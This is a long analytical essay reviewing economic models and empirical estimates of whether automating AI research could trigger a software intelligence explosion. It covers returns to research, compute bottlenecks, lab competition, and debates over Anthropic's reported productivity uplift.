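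Engineers can easily change a network's overall shape, but this makes surprisingly little difference to its performance. Kaplan and colleagues found that a network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. By their power law, though, reducing loss by 3 percent takes about 1.8 times as much compute.

To build a better version of itself, an AI has to train and test new networks, as human engineers do. This makes the old scenario of a machine rewriting itself in hours hard to believe for systems like today's.

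But an AI doesn't have to understand a network to train a better one, and proponents expect AI to search through training methods far faster than people can. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) shows what one step of such a search might look like, though the researchers were human. They changed the optimizer, the rule that adjusts a network's numbers after each batch of text. The usual optimizer, AdamW, averages recent corrections over a memory of fixed length. The researchers let the memory lengthen as training went on, and added damping because a simple version was unstable.

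In their tests, AdamW needed up to 40 percent more compute to reach the same loss. The advantage over AdamW grew as they scaled the models from 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. If gains of this size multiplied together, a little more than six of them would produce the eightfold saving in the earlier example. Because the loss can be computed automatically, an AI could try many such changes without a person judging each one.

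However, small tests can favor methods that do worse at large scale. Ferbach and colleagues note that optimizers with similar results on small networks can behave very differently on large ones, and the advantage of some well-known alternatives shrinks with scale. Their project used as much computing as one Nvidia H100 chip could do in about 22 years. Interconnects raises a different doubt, that a search for lower loss would never have led anyone to train GPT-3. Opacity therefore rules out one route to an intelligence explosion and makes another slower and more expensive, but still possible.

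### How close the rivals are

Hanson expected AI developers to advance together, and the record since GPT-4 mostly supports him. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 held the top ECI score for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

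Some of those changes may be noise. Epoch's range for GPT-5, about 147 to 156, is wider than the gap between GPT-5 and several later models. But if noise can account for the changes, that also suggests the leaders are close. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third on a separate index in September 2026.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, aren't far behind either. Epoch AI earlier put their average lag at three months, and since January 2026 it has been four months, or 8 ECI points. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags on some specialized tests, with 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities and about 7 months in reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. Companies also buy training data that closely resembles popular benchmarks, so public scores may make followers look closer than they are.

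Still, a lag of a few months is short. Followers can hire people from the leader, read published research and train on the outputs of stronger models. Anyone who expects one project to get far ahead of everyone else has to explain why these ways of catching up would stop working.

Proponents answer that a strong feedback loop could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose the leader is four months ahead when it automates its research and begins to work five times faster. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader will have done twenty months' work at the old pace, or more than eight years' work if the speed-up is 25-fold. The rival then speeds up too, and may stay four calendar months behind while the gap in ability grows very large.

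This arithmetic is correct, and the record of close competition can't refute it, because the loop was weak or absent during those years. But the argument depends on the leader keeping the advantage to itself. If the speed-up comes from models that the company also sells, its rivals can buy much of it. A company that kept its best models for internal use would avoid this, and its lead wouldn't appear in an index of released models.

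## Economic models of how strong the feedback is

A leader's head start will keep growing only if each improvement in its AI brings the next one sooner. Economists study this with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research drives technological progress. Applied to AI, the model tracks the level of software, S, and research input, R. S doubles when a company can get the same performance from half the computation. R is the amount of work going into better software.

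### The simplest loop

In the model, software grows at the rate

c × S^(−β) × R^λ

where c is a constant. The exponent λ describes what extra research buys. If λ is 1, twice as much research makes software grow twice as fast, but if researchers partly duplicate one another's work, λ is lower. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same amount of research produces only half the growth rate once software has doubled.

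As long as people do the research, R depends mostly on hiring. The feedback loop is complete when AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden make this assumption in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* and also hold experiment compute constant. Substituting S for R makes the growth rate proportional to S^(λ−β), so each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

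Each doubling of software takes less time than the last if r = λ/β is above 1. Suppose β = 1 and the first doubling takes twelve months. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the last, so the second takes about ten and a half months and the tenth about three and a half. Infinitely many doublings would take less than eight years in total. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the last, and the tenth takes about three and a half years. At r = 1, software keeps doubling every twelve months.

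A value of r above 1 doesn't determine how fast the acceleration is, because that also depends on β. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 93 percent as long as the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes about fifteen years.

Nobody expects software to become infinitely good. The model also assumes that improvement is continuous and that every gain takes effect immediately. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time needed to complete each feedback loop shrinks rapidly toward zero. In the example with β = 1 and r = 1.2, the eleventh doubling would take three months, which is about how long a company now needs to train a leading model. After that, growth can't follow the model's curve unless training gets faster too. Growth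 could still be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time, and most proponents would consider that dramatic enough.

A high r can lead to explosive progress only when the technology being improved also does the research. The rise in research effort that Bloom and colleagues found was needed to sustain Moore's law implies an r of about 5 for chips. Chip progress still didn't explode, because people were doing the research.

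### Putting a number on r

AI has not yet done all the research itself, so economists estimate r from human research. When research input and software both grow at steady rates, their effects on software's growth rate must cancel out, so λ times the growth rate of research input equals β times the growth rate of software. Dividing software's growth rate by that of research input therefore gives r. The number of researchers at leading AI companies has recently grown roughly 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, r is about 1.6 if software efficiency doubles every six months and about 0.8 if it doubles every twelve.

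Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this method in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Most of their evidence concerns the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. For language models, Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95 percent range of 5 to 14 months. That estimate leaves out gains from fine-tuning, better prompts and tools. A less formal analysis found that the amount of text a model could process per dollar doubled every 3.6 months, but this figure includes the effects of cheaper chips and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson chose a doubling time between the two estimates, about six months.

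Efficiency has improved at very different speeds in other fields. It doubled every 15 or 16 months in image recognition and every 25 days in the computer game Dota, though the Dota figure covers a much shorter period. Among computer algorithms in general, nearly half the classes researchers examined had seen basically no gain on very large problems in several decades. A future kind of AI could therefore have a very different r from today's language models.

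*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares its own estimate with earlier ones, including two from researchers writing with Epoch AI. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied computer chess, and Ho and Parker Whitfill later studied language models and computer vision.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Efficiency gains in several fields | None given | 1 to 4 |
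| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running and training models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, which favors proponents, but four of the six ranges extend below 1. The ranges also don't cover all of the uncertainty, because the method leaves things out.

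Estimates of r count a gain when a new model does the same job with less compute, but not always when a model does something new. ChatGPT was a modified GPT-3.5 in a convenient interface, and it is hard to say how many doublings of efficiency that was equivalent to. Eth and Davidson think such improvements in capability may have mattered even more than efficiency. If so, the estimates are too low.

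Counting only researchers as the input pushes the estimate the other way. AI companies were also buying far more chips for experiments during these years, and if those chips contributed to better software, researchers working with a fixed stock of chips would achieve less. Algorithmic gains have also depended on larger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of it was independent of the scale of training. If only that part counted, r would be around 0.1. That is too low, since a company with today's chips could still discover methods that help at its present scale, but it shows how much r could fall if training compute stopped growing.

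### A test that doesn't wait for full automation

The simplest loop describes what would happen after AI took over all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) look for a condition that can be checked while people are still involved. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent.

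They separate two feedback loops. In the first, existing algorithms directly affect how fast researchers find new ones. This loop's elasticity is normally below 1 because ideas usually get harder to find. In the second, the "core loop", better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Its strength is the product of those two steps' elasticities. If the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1, progress accelerates even without growth in staff or chips. The simplest model is a special case in which the first loop contributes 1 − β and the core loop contributes λ, so the total exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β.

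To connect this condition to data, they rewrite it as a requirement that three numbers multiply to more than 1: r, how much research effort grows as AI becomes more capable, and how much AI capabilities improve as algorithms get better. They set r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have tripled each year. To estimate the last number, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which each doubling of training compute has added about 4.5 points, and assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount.

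With r at 1, the loop sustains itself if doubling efficiency also doubles research effort. Spread over 4.5 points, that doubling is about 15 percent more research effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

The paper's rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 percent per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had found no conclusive benefit to engineers from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey about another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers said it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Passing the test would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

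Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high, and engineering is only part of research. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean a gain of only 2 to 4 percent per point. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the loop would now be just about strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point has been increasing, so their result is a better guide to the past two years than to the next two.

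They describe a second way to estimate the missing number, by multiplying the share of research spending that goes to running AI by an exponent for how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the same one. Older estimates put this exponent at 0.15 to 0.3. At the top of that range, a company would need to spend about half its research budget on running AI before the loop could sustain itself, and at the bottom, all of it. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute that AI uses for internal coding rose 100-fold in six months, but without a starting level, the share could still be small.

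The test is also sensitive to its inputs. One published estimate of algorithmic progress, which tries to include everything from training to fine-tuning, is tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research inputs, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent a point, below the engineers' 9 percent. The paper's conclusion that the feedback isn't yet strong enough is reasonable, but changing this one input would reverse it.

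Two of the economists said much the same in a July note published by METR (2026). They called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and wrote they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### More researchers or better ones

Tadepalli, who works at the research organization GovAI, starts by noting that the simplest model of the feedback loop treats research labor as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a great one. This has the odd implication that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

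He therefore divides AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of inference compute on the tasks it can do. He also counts doing a task better as efficiency, which is not how most people use the word.

An intelligence explosion requires AI both to take on new tasks and to need less computing power to run. If AI only becomes more efficient, it finishes its own tasks almost instantly, and progress is then limited by the tasks people still do. If AI only takes on new tasks, the company spreads the same computing power over more of them and has no more AI researchers than before. Both kinds of progress must outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and the slower one determines the overall pace.

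Each has its own r, and each r has to exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli starts with the falling price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, this implies a 3.2-fold efficiency gain a year. Because that estimate comes from few models over a short period, he pools it with three estimates of training efficiency and gets about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff have grown about 2.4-fold a year, so r for efficiency is 1.07, barely above 1.

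Capability is harder to measure, since nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that AI completes with a 50 percent success rate. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of its growth to software and the rest to more compute. He calculates from the mix of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before.

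This has a large effect because the remaining human tasks limit how much research gets done. Under his assumptions, halving the share of work that only people can do raises the company's maximum research output, given unlimited AI labor, about sixfold. His r for capability is 3.45.

He then ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the runs. He warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on how he chose the ranges. His more useful finding is that efficiency was the weaker condition in 80 percent of runs. No run with efficiency growth in the slowest fifth led to an explosion, while 85 percent of runs in the fastest fifth did.

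The capability result appears to have a wide margin, but it relies on METR's tests resembling real research. Naam points to OpenAI's own records, in which its models completed research tasks of about 15 minutes without help 80 percent of the time over the first seven months of 2026. July was no better than the average. In Tadepalli's model, capability would become the obstacle if the length of task that AI can complete took longer than about 15 months to double. Seven months without growth suggest that this might be happening on real work, though researchers may also have been giving better models harder tasks.

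Tadepalli's efficiency result is fragile for simpler reasons. A drop of only about 6.5 percent would bring it from 1.07 to 1. His model also leaves out experimental compute, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips for experiments would stop an explosion that it otherwise allows.

### Two estimates from skeptics

Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, which puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2 if break-even is 1, as in the condition used by Cunningham and colleagues. Their 9 percent, against a threshold of 15 percent, corresponds to a strength of about 0.6. Much of the difference could come from the productivity figure. With the gains of 1.4 to 2 times from METR's survey, their condition gives a strength of 0.14 to 0.28, which is much closer to Naam's range.

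Naam doesn't think removing people from the research process would solve the problem of diminishing returns. He distinguishes AI that makes researchers more productive, AI that works increasingly independently but still faces diminishing returns, and a runaway loop, which would need accelerating returns. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point but doubts it will reach the runaway stage without a major conceptual breakthrough.

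This is a stronger claim than saying that today's loop is weak. If a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 still applied when AI did all the research, r would be below every range in the table above. It could be that low if most past gains depended on growing compute, as Gundlach and colleagues' figures suggest. But a skeptic who accepts the published estimates of r needs another reason to expect the loop to fail after full automation.

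One such reason is that copies of an AI may be poor substitutes for a growing research community. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that running more agents in parallel lets a company solve many problems faster but helps much less with harder ones, and that the gains may even stop. In the simplest loop, this means a low λ. A λ estimated from people could be too high, because human researchers differ in training and taste, while copies of one model may all try the same things. Naam admits that there is less experimental data than he would like, and that most of it concerns today's agents.

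The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also think an explosion is unlikely. They find that AI progress has sped up, but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They conclude from an economic model of self-improvement that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In the simplest loop, this means β is above zero, which most proponents already accept. To rule out an explosion, they would have to show that difficulty grows faster than AI research labor would once AI was doing the work. Rising costs matter more to a company that has to keep buying chips than to one that can get much more from the chips it has.

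### Why the models disagree

The biggest difference is how much of the research AI is doing. If a 1 percent increase in AI labor raises total research effort by f percent, the loop sustains itself when r × f is above 1. With r at 1.2, f has to exceed 0.83, but with r at 2 it only has to exceed 0.5. Eth and Davidson ask what happens when AI can do everything, so they set f at 1. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure a value closer to today's. Someone could accept a high r and a weak loop today, and still expect an explosion once AI takes over more of the work.

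Even full automation might not bring f to 1. If labor accounted for only a third of research effort and chips for experiments the rest, f would stop at a third, and r would have to exceed 3. Eth and Davidson reply that with better algorithms, experiments and training runs also need less compute, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. How well labor can replace compute, measured by the elasticity of substitution σ, therefore matters as much as r.

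Tadepalli doesn't assume that automation is ever complete. His model permits an explosion while people still do some of the work, provided that their share shrinks fast enough. Progress can keep accelerating even though, as skeptics usually point out, one task AI can't do will hold back all the others, as long as that task keeps getting smaller.

The models also differ in how they represent better AI. The simplest loop treats an AI that can do something new as equivalent to some number of copies of the old one. Tadepalli rejects this assumption for research as a whole but makes it within each task, so an AI with better judgment than any human researcher counts only as a more efficient AI. Many proponents expect the largest gains to come from such judgment. If they are right, his efficiency figure, which is based on the cost of reaching fixed scores, could badly understate what a superhuman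 researcher would add.

Most of the calculations assume that returns stay constant, but they could rise or fall. Cunningham and colleagues show how a loop that is strong enough to sustain itself can still die out. If training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency would only double even if AI eliminated the compute needed for that process. Some improvements also have a natural ceiling. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. AI may be best at this sort of optimization because the results are easy to check, and it could produce an impressive spurt of progress that ends when the easy gains run out.

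An acceleration measured inside an AI company can't settle which economic model is right if the company's inputs are also growing. Hyperdimensional notes that critics made this point about METR's finding at Anthropic, where spending on compute was rising even faster than capabilities. A better test would use figures that AI companies could collect but mostly don't publish: how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI, and how many technical advances come from AI. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, nearly twice as much as knowing all the simulations' other inputs combined.

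## Estimates of whether research labor can replace computing power

Suppose an AI company gained an unlimited supply of excellent AI researchers but no new chips. If its software then improved twice as fast as before, a software intelligence explosion would be very unlikely even if r is high. If it improved a thousand times as fast, the shortage of chips would hardly matter, at least at first. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), calls a shortage of compute the best objection to an explosion, though it doesn't persuade him.

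### A ceiling on the speed of progress

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experimental compute and L is research labor, with each set to 1 at today's level. The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how much compute matters today. The exponent ρ determines how well one input replaces the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1−ρ).

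If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows, so with chips fixed at K = 1, Y can't rise above a^(1/ρ). With equal weights, this ceiling is 32 times today's pace at ρ = −0.2 but only twice today's pace at ρ = −1. When ρ is 0 or above, there is no ceiling.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labor | Pace with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8 | 4 |
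| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | No ceiling |

The ceilings also depend on the weights. At ρ = −0.2, a weight of two-thirds on compute lowers the ceiling from 32 to about 8, while a weight of one-third raises it to 243.

At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, but an explosion still requires r to exceed 1/(1−a), which is 3 if compute's weight, a, is two-thirds. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess that this weight is about right, based on how AI companies divide their research spending. Their highest central estimate of r is 1.89. They also calculated r from OpenAI's growth in compute spending (about 3.7-fold a year) and staff (about 2.3-fold), together with a rough tripling in the training efficiency of language models. The result was just below 1, even before any adjustment for fixed chips.

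Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, find that when σ is above 1, abundant labor can substitute for scarce compute, so an r above 1 is enough for an explosion. When σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, since people could then set off an explosion without AI.

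### What the spending of four companies reveals

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company for one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries during those years. A company that wants to keep its costs down should respond by using more compute per researcher, and σ is the size of that response. If the price of labor relative to compute rises by 1 percent and compute per researcher rises by more than 1 percent, σ is above 1.

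Whitfill and Wu first estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes. But a company that plans to train a very large model may have to test its ideas on models nearly as large. For their second estimate, they therefore replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its leading models, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. This gave a σ of −0.10, a value that is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more of these large experiments.

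The two estimates differ because compute got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. Companies were spending a growing share of their research money on compute. Since the price of each unit of computation was falling, they seemed to be replacing labor with compute. But leading models grew so quickly that the cost of a full-scale experiment rose faster than wages. Measured in experiments, companies were spending a growing share of their budgets on something whose price was rising, which suggests they couldn't replace it with labor.

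The data are too limited to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. As a result, the number of large experiments never changes in their data. The second estimate in effect depends on whether companies with training runs of a given size employed fewer people when labor became relatively expensive. They didn't, but fast-growing companies could have had many other reasons to hire.

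The ratio between training and research compute is also doubtful. Epoch AI traces the figures to press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024 and $1 billion on research compute spread over several years. But Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of roughly $5 billion in research and development compute went to the final training runs behind released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. An error of the same factor every year would change neither estimate, but if the error varied over time, both could be wrong, the second badly so.

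The estimates also depend on the years covered and how compute prices are calculated. Using only data from 2020 onward reduces the first estimate to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so σ could easily be below 1. A different way of calculating compute prices gives 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call this result qualitatively similar, although it is below the threshold of 1. It would still allow a ceiling of around 300 times today's pace with equal weights. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

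Their model suggests that AI researchers could escape the bottleneck only if they kept learning from ever smaller experiments. If they learned to predict the results of a full-scale experiment from one a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many useful experiments. But that gain would happen only once, and the bottleneck would return as labor continued to grow.

### The exchange between Epoch AI and Davidson

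In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that compute is a bottleneck because research needs data from experiments as well as thought. Among the kinds of software they considered, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This pattern is only weak evidence of a bottleneck, because a boom in investment could have paid for both more chips and more researchers. They concede that it doesn't show how well labor could replace compute.

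Erdil and Barnett turn to American manufacturing, where one study put σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital, at 0.7. If research labor and computing power are given equal weight, this value would cap AI progress at five or six times today's pace. Erdil and Barnett say that would make a software explosion fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson couldn't tell where the tenfold limit came from, but a simple calculation gives a similar one. If each doubling of efficiency halves the pace that the same research effort can achieve, a sixfold speed-up is cancelled out once software is six times as efficient. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that all this evidence is poor, and conclude that an explosion is unlikely by default.

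Davidson doubts that estimates of the elasticity of substitution (σ) from factories apply to AI research. In the studies behind them, the ratio of labor to capital typically changes by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would increase research labor by several orders of magnitude with the number of chips fixed. The studies also tend to cover short periods, and σ seems to be closer to 1 over longer ones, perhaps because firms find new ways of working that use more of whichever input is plentiful. He thinks fast AI researchers might reorganize their work in days or weeks. These are good reasons to distrust an estimate of 0.7, but they don't establish a higher one, and testing new ways to do research may itself take compute.

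Factory studies measure the number of workers but not their skill. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. If that is right, better human researchers alone would be enough to reach the ceiling implied by the factory studies. The survey is small and its answers are guesses, but it is about AI research rather than manufacturing.

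The most important point in his reply, which he also made with Eth, is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If doubling software efficiency doubles both the number of experiments and the number of AI researchers, the two inputs grow together and σ no longer matters. A skeptic can answer that only experiments close to the scale of the largest training runs count. With a fixed stock of chips, better algorithms don't increase the number of these experiments, because the company also uses the algorithms to train a more capable leading model.

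Davidson points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run therefore fell, yet algorithms kept improving. This is his best argument, and it makes a σ close to zero hard to believe. But in separate work, Davidson suggests that progress may have continued because each new scale of hardware gave researchers new easy discoveries to make, which a fixed stock of chips wouldn't do.

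According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, growth in training compute slowed while companies kept building data centers, which left them more compute relative to the size of a training run. If large experiments had been the bottleneck, this should have sped up progress. METR did find an acceleration at Anthropic, but AI assistance was improving over the same period, so the two causes are hard to separate.

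Davidson also expects AI researchers to choose experiments better. They could design more informative tests, stop unpromising ones early and make the code more efficient. This could save a lot of compute, but the savings have a limit. Once the company has eliminated the waste, it will still need more experiments for each new idea as ideas keep getting harder to find.

His last route around the bottleneck is to avoid compute-heavy experiments altogether, perhaps by building better tools around a finished model or having models generate training data. Only one such route has to work, so a skeptic has the difficult task of showing that a shortage of compute would block them all. But a proponent still has to show that at least one route that needs little compute would produce enough progress, and better tools may do little for a model that lacks the underlying ability.

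Davidson's estimate of ρ depends on his judgment about the maximum speed-up a company could get from unlimited labor. After discussing this with AI researchers, he finds a maximum below 10x implausible and one below 30x somewhat implausible. He therefore thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. He admits that a skeptic could accept a lower maximum.

Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. This is hard to reconcile with the lower end of his range for ρ. If efficiency now triples every year, unlimited labor initially makes progress 32 times faster, and each doubling of efficiency then slows the pace by 29 percent (β = 0.5), a 100,000-fold gain would take about 18 years. An explosion on Davidson's schedule therefore requires a ρ much closer to zero, or experiments that need less and less computing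 power.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence on whether research labor can replace computing power mixed. Its 22 authors include Davidson and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper says the limited data suggest that a software explosion isn't possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as leading training runs grow. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales, though researchers can already extrapolate from very small ones in some cases.

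### How AI companies work with the chips they have

In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute on work other than final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar proportions for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly developed models. Companies evidently value experiments highly, as skeptics would expect. But these figures reflect the value of additional compute to today's researchers, and don't show how many of the experiments a much larger and more capable research staff could do without.

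No leading AI company has had to work with a fixed stock of chips for long. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple what it spent in 2025.

Researchers' own guesses imply a somewhat lower weight on compute than Ho and Whitfill use. The informal guess of a 2.5-fold slowdown with a tenth of the compute corresponds to a weight of 0.4 if σ is 1. In that case r would have to exceed only about 1.7, and Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models would exceed that threshold. A modest disagreement about how much compute matters today can therefore reverse the conclusion even if everyone agrees on σ.

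Skeptics have better evidence in the finding that algorithmic gains depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that efficiency in the initial training of language models improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of roughly 98-fold and 8-fold. Cunningham and colleagues also consider an extreme case in which training compute sets a limit on how much better algorithms can help. Once algorithms reach that limit, further improvements add nothing until the company gets more chips.

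But researchers may have found methods suited to large models because companies were building ever larger models and funding methods that worked on them. A company that expected its number of chips to stay fixed would have reason to look for methods that made better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories do to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues think a rapid software acceleration could therefore still be possible. Past data can't show how well this search would work, because large companies have had little reason to try it.

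Laboratories with fewer chips come closest to testing whether research labor can replace computing power. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* examines how DeepSeek apparently caught up with OpenAI's o1 model within months while using less training compute. DeepSeek may have done so partly by learning from what had already worked. A company that knows a method is worth pursuing can skip many of the experiments that led others to it. DeepSeek's success shows that a laboratory can catch up with less compute, but an AI company at the frontier would have no leader's results to learn from.

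Ideas spread from laboratories outside the leading companies. Ho and Whitfill note that language models commonly use residual connections, which carry information past some of a network's layers and were heavily inspired by earlier work in computer vision. They also acknowledge that methods from outside may be less useful to the big companies if nobody knows whether they work at large scale.

To get better evidence, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many software advances they make. They also want to test how well methods developed on small training runs carry over to large ones, although only a few organizations could afford the largest tests. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the much cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

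Such a survey could show how much compute matters today, but it would provide little evidence about the ceiling. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.41 times faster if there is no ceiling and 1.33 times faster if the ceiling is 2. No manager could reliably tell these apart. With a hundred times as many researchers, progress is 10 times faster without a ceiling and just under 2 times faster with one, so managers would have to imagine a change much larger than doubling for their answers to help estimate the ceiling.

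### Converting uplift into overall progress

This uncertainty became a practical problem in April 2026, when Anthropic published its safety report on Claude Mythos Preview. The company treats a doubling of the overall pace of AI progress as a "dramatic acceleration" relevant to the risks of automated research. It claimed that doubling the pace through higher productivity would require about ten times the productivity uplift it had observed. Employees had reported an uplift of about fourfold, so the required uplift seems to be about fortyfold.

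Ryan Greenblatt disputes this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He assumes that the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labor measures how fast people work. This is the formula with σ = 1. If everyone works four times faster on the same chips, algorithms improve about 2.15 times faster. He attributes two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, whose growth doesn't speed up. Overall progress is then about 1.75 times faster, and doubling it would require people to work about 5.3 times faster. Greenblatt says a model from the AI Futures Project would put that requirement at around 8 times faster.

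He is unsure of the exponents and thinks the one on labor could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Even at 0.3, doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 21, half of what Anthropic seems to claim. With equal weights and his assumption about training runs, Anthropic's claim would require σ to be about 0.6. If this reading of the claim is right, Anthropic expects compute to limit progress more than the manufacturing estimate that Erdil and Barnett used would imply.

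But it isn't clear that Anthropic and Greenblatt mean the same thing by uplift. For Greenblatt, a fourfold uplift means that AI tools help a company as much as it would help to have staff who worked four times as fast without them. He doubts that Anthropic had reached this level, and guesses that the figure was about 1.55. Anthropic's employees may instead have estimated how much longer their current work would take without AI. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt explains that such estimates are much higher because people have shifted toward tasks that AI does well, including some that are less valuable.

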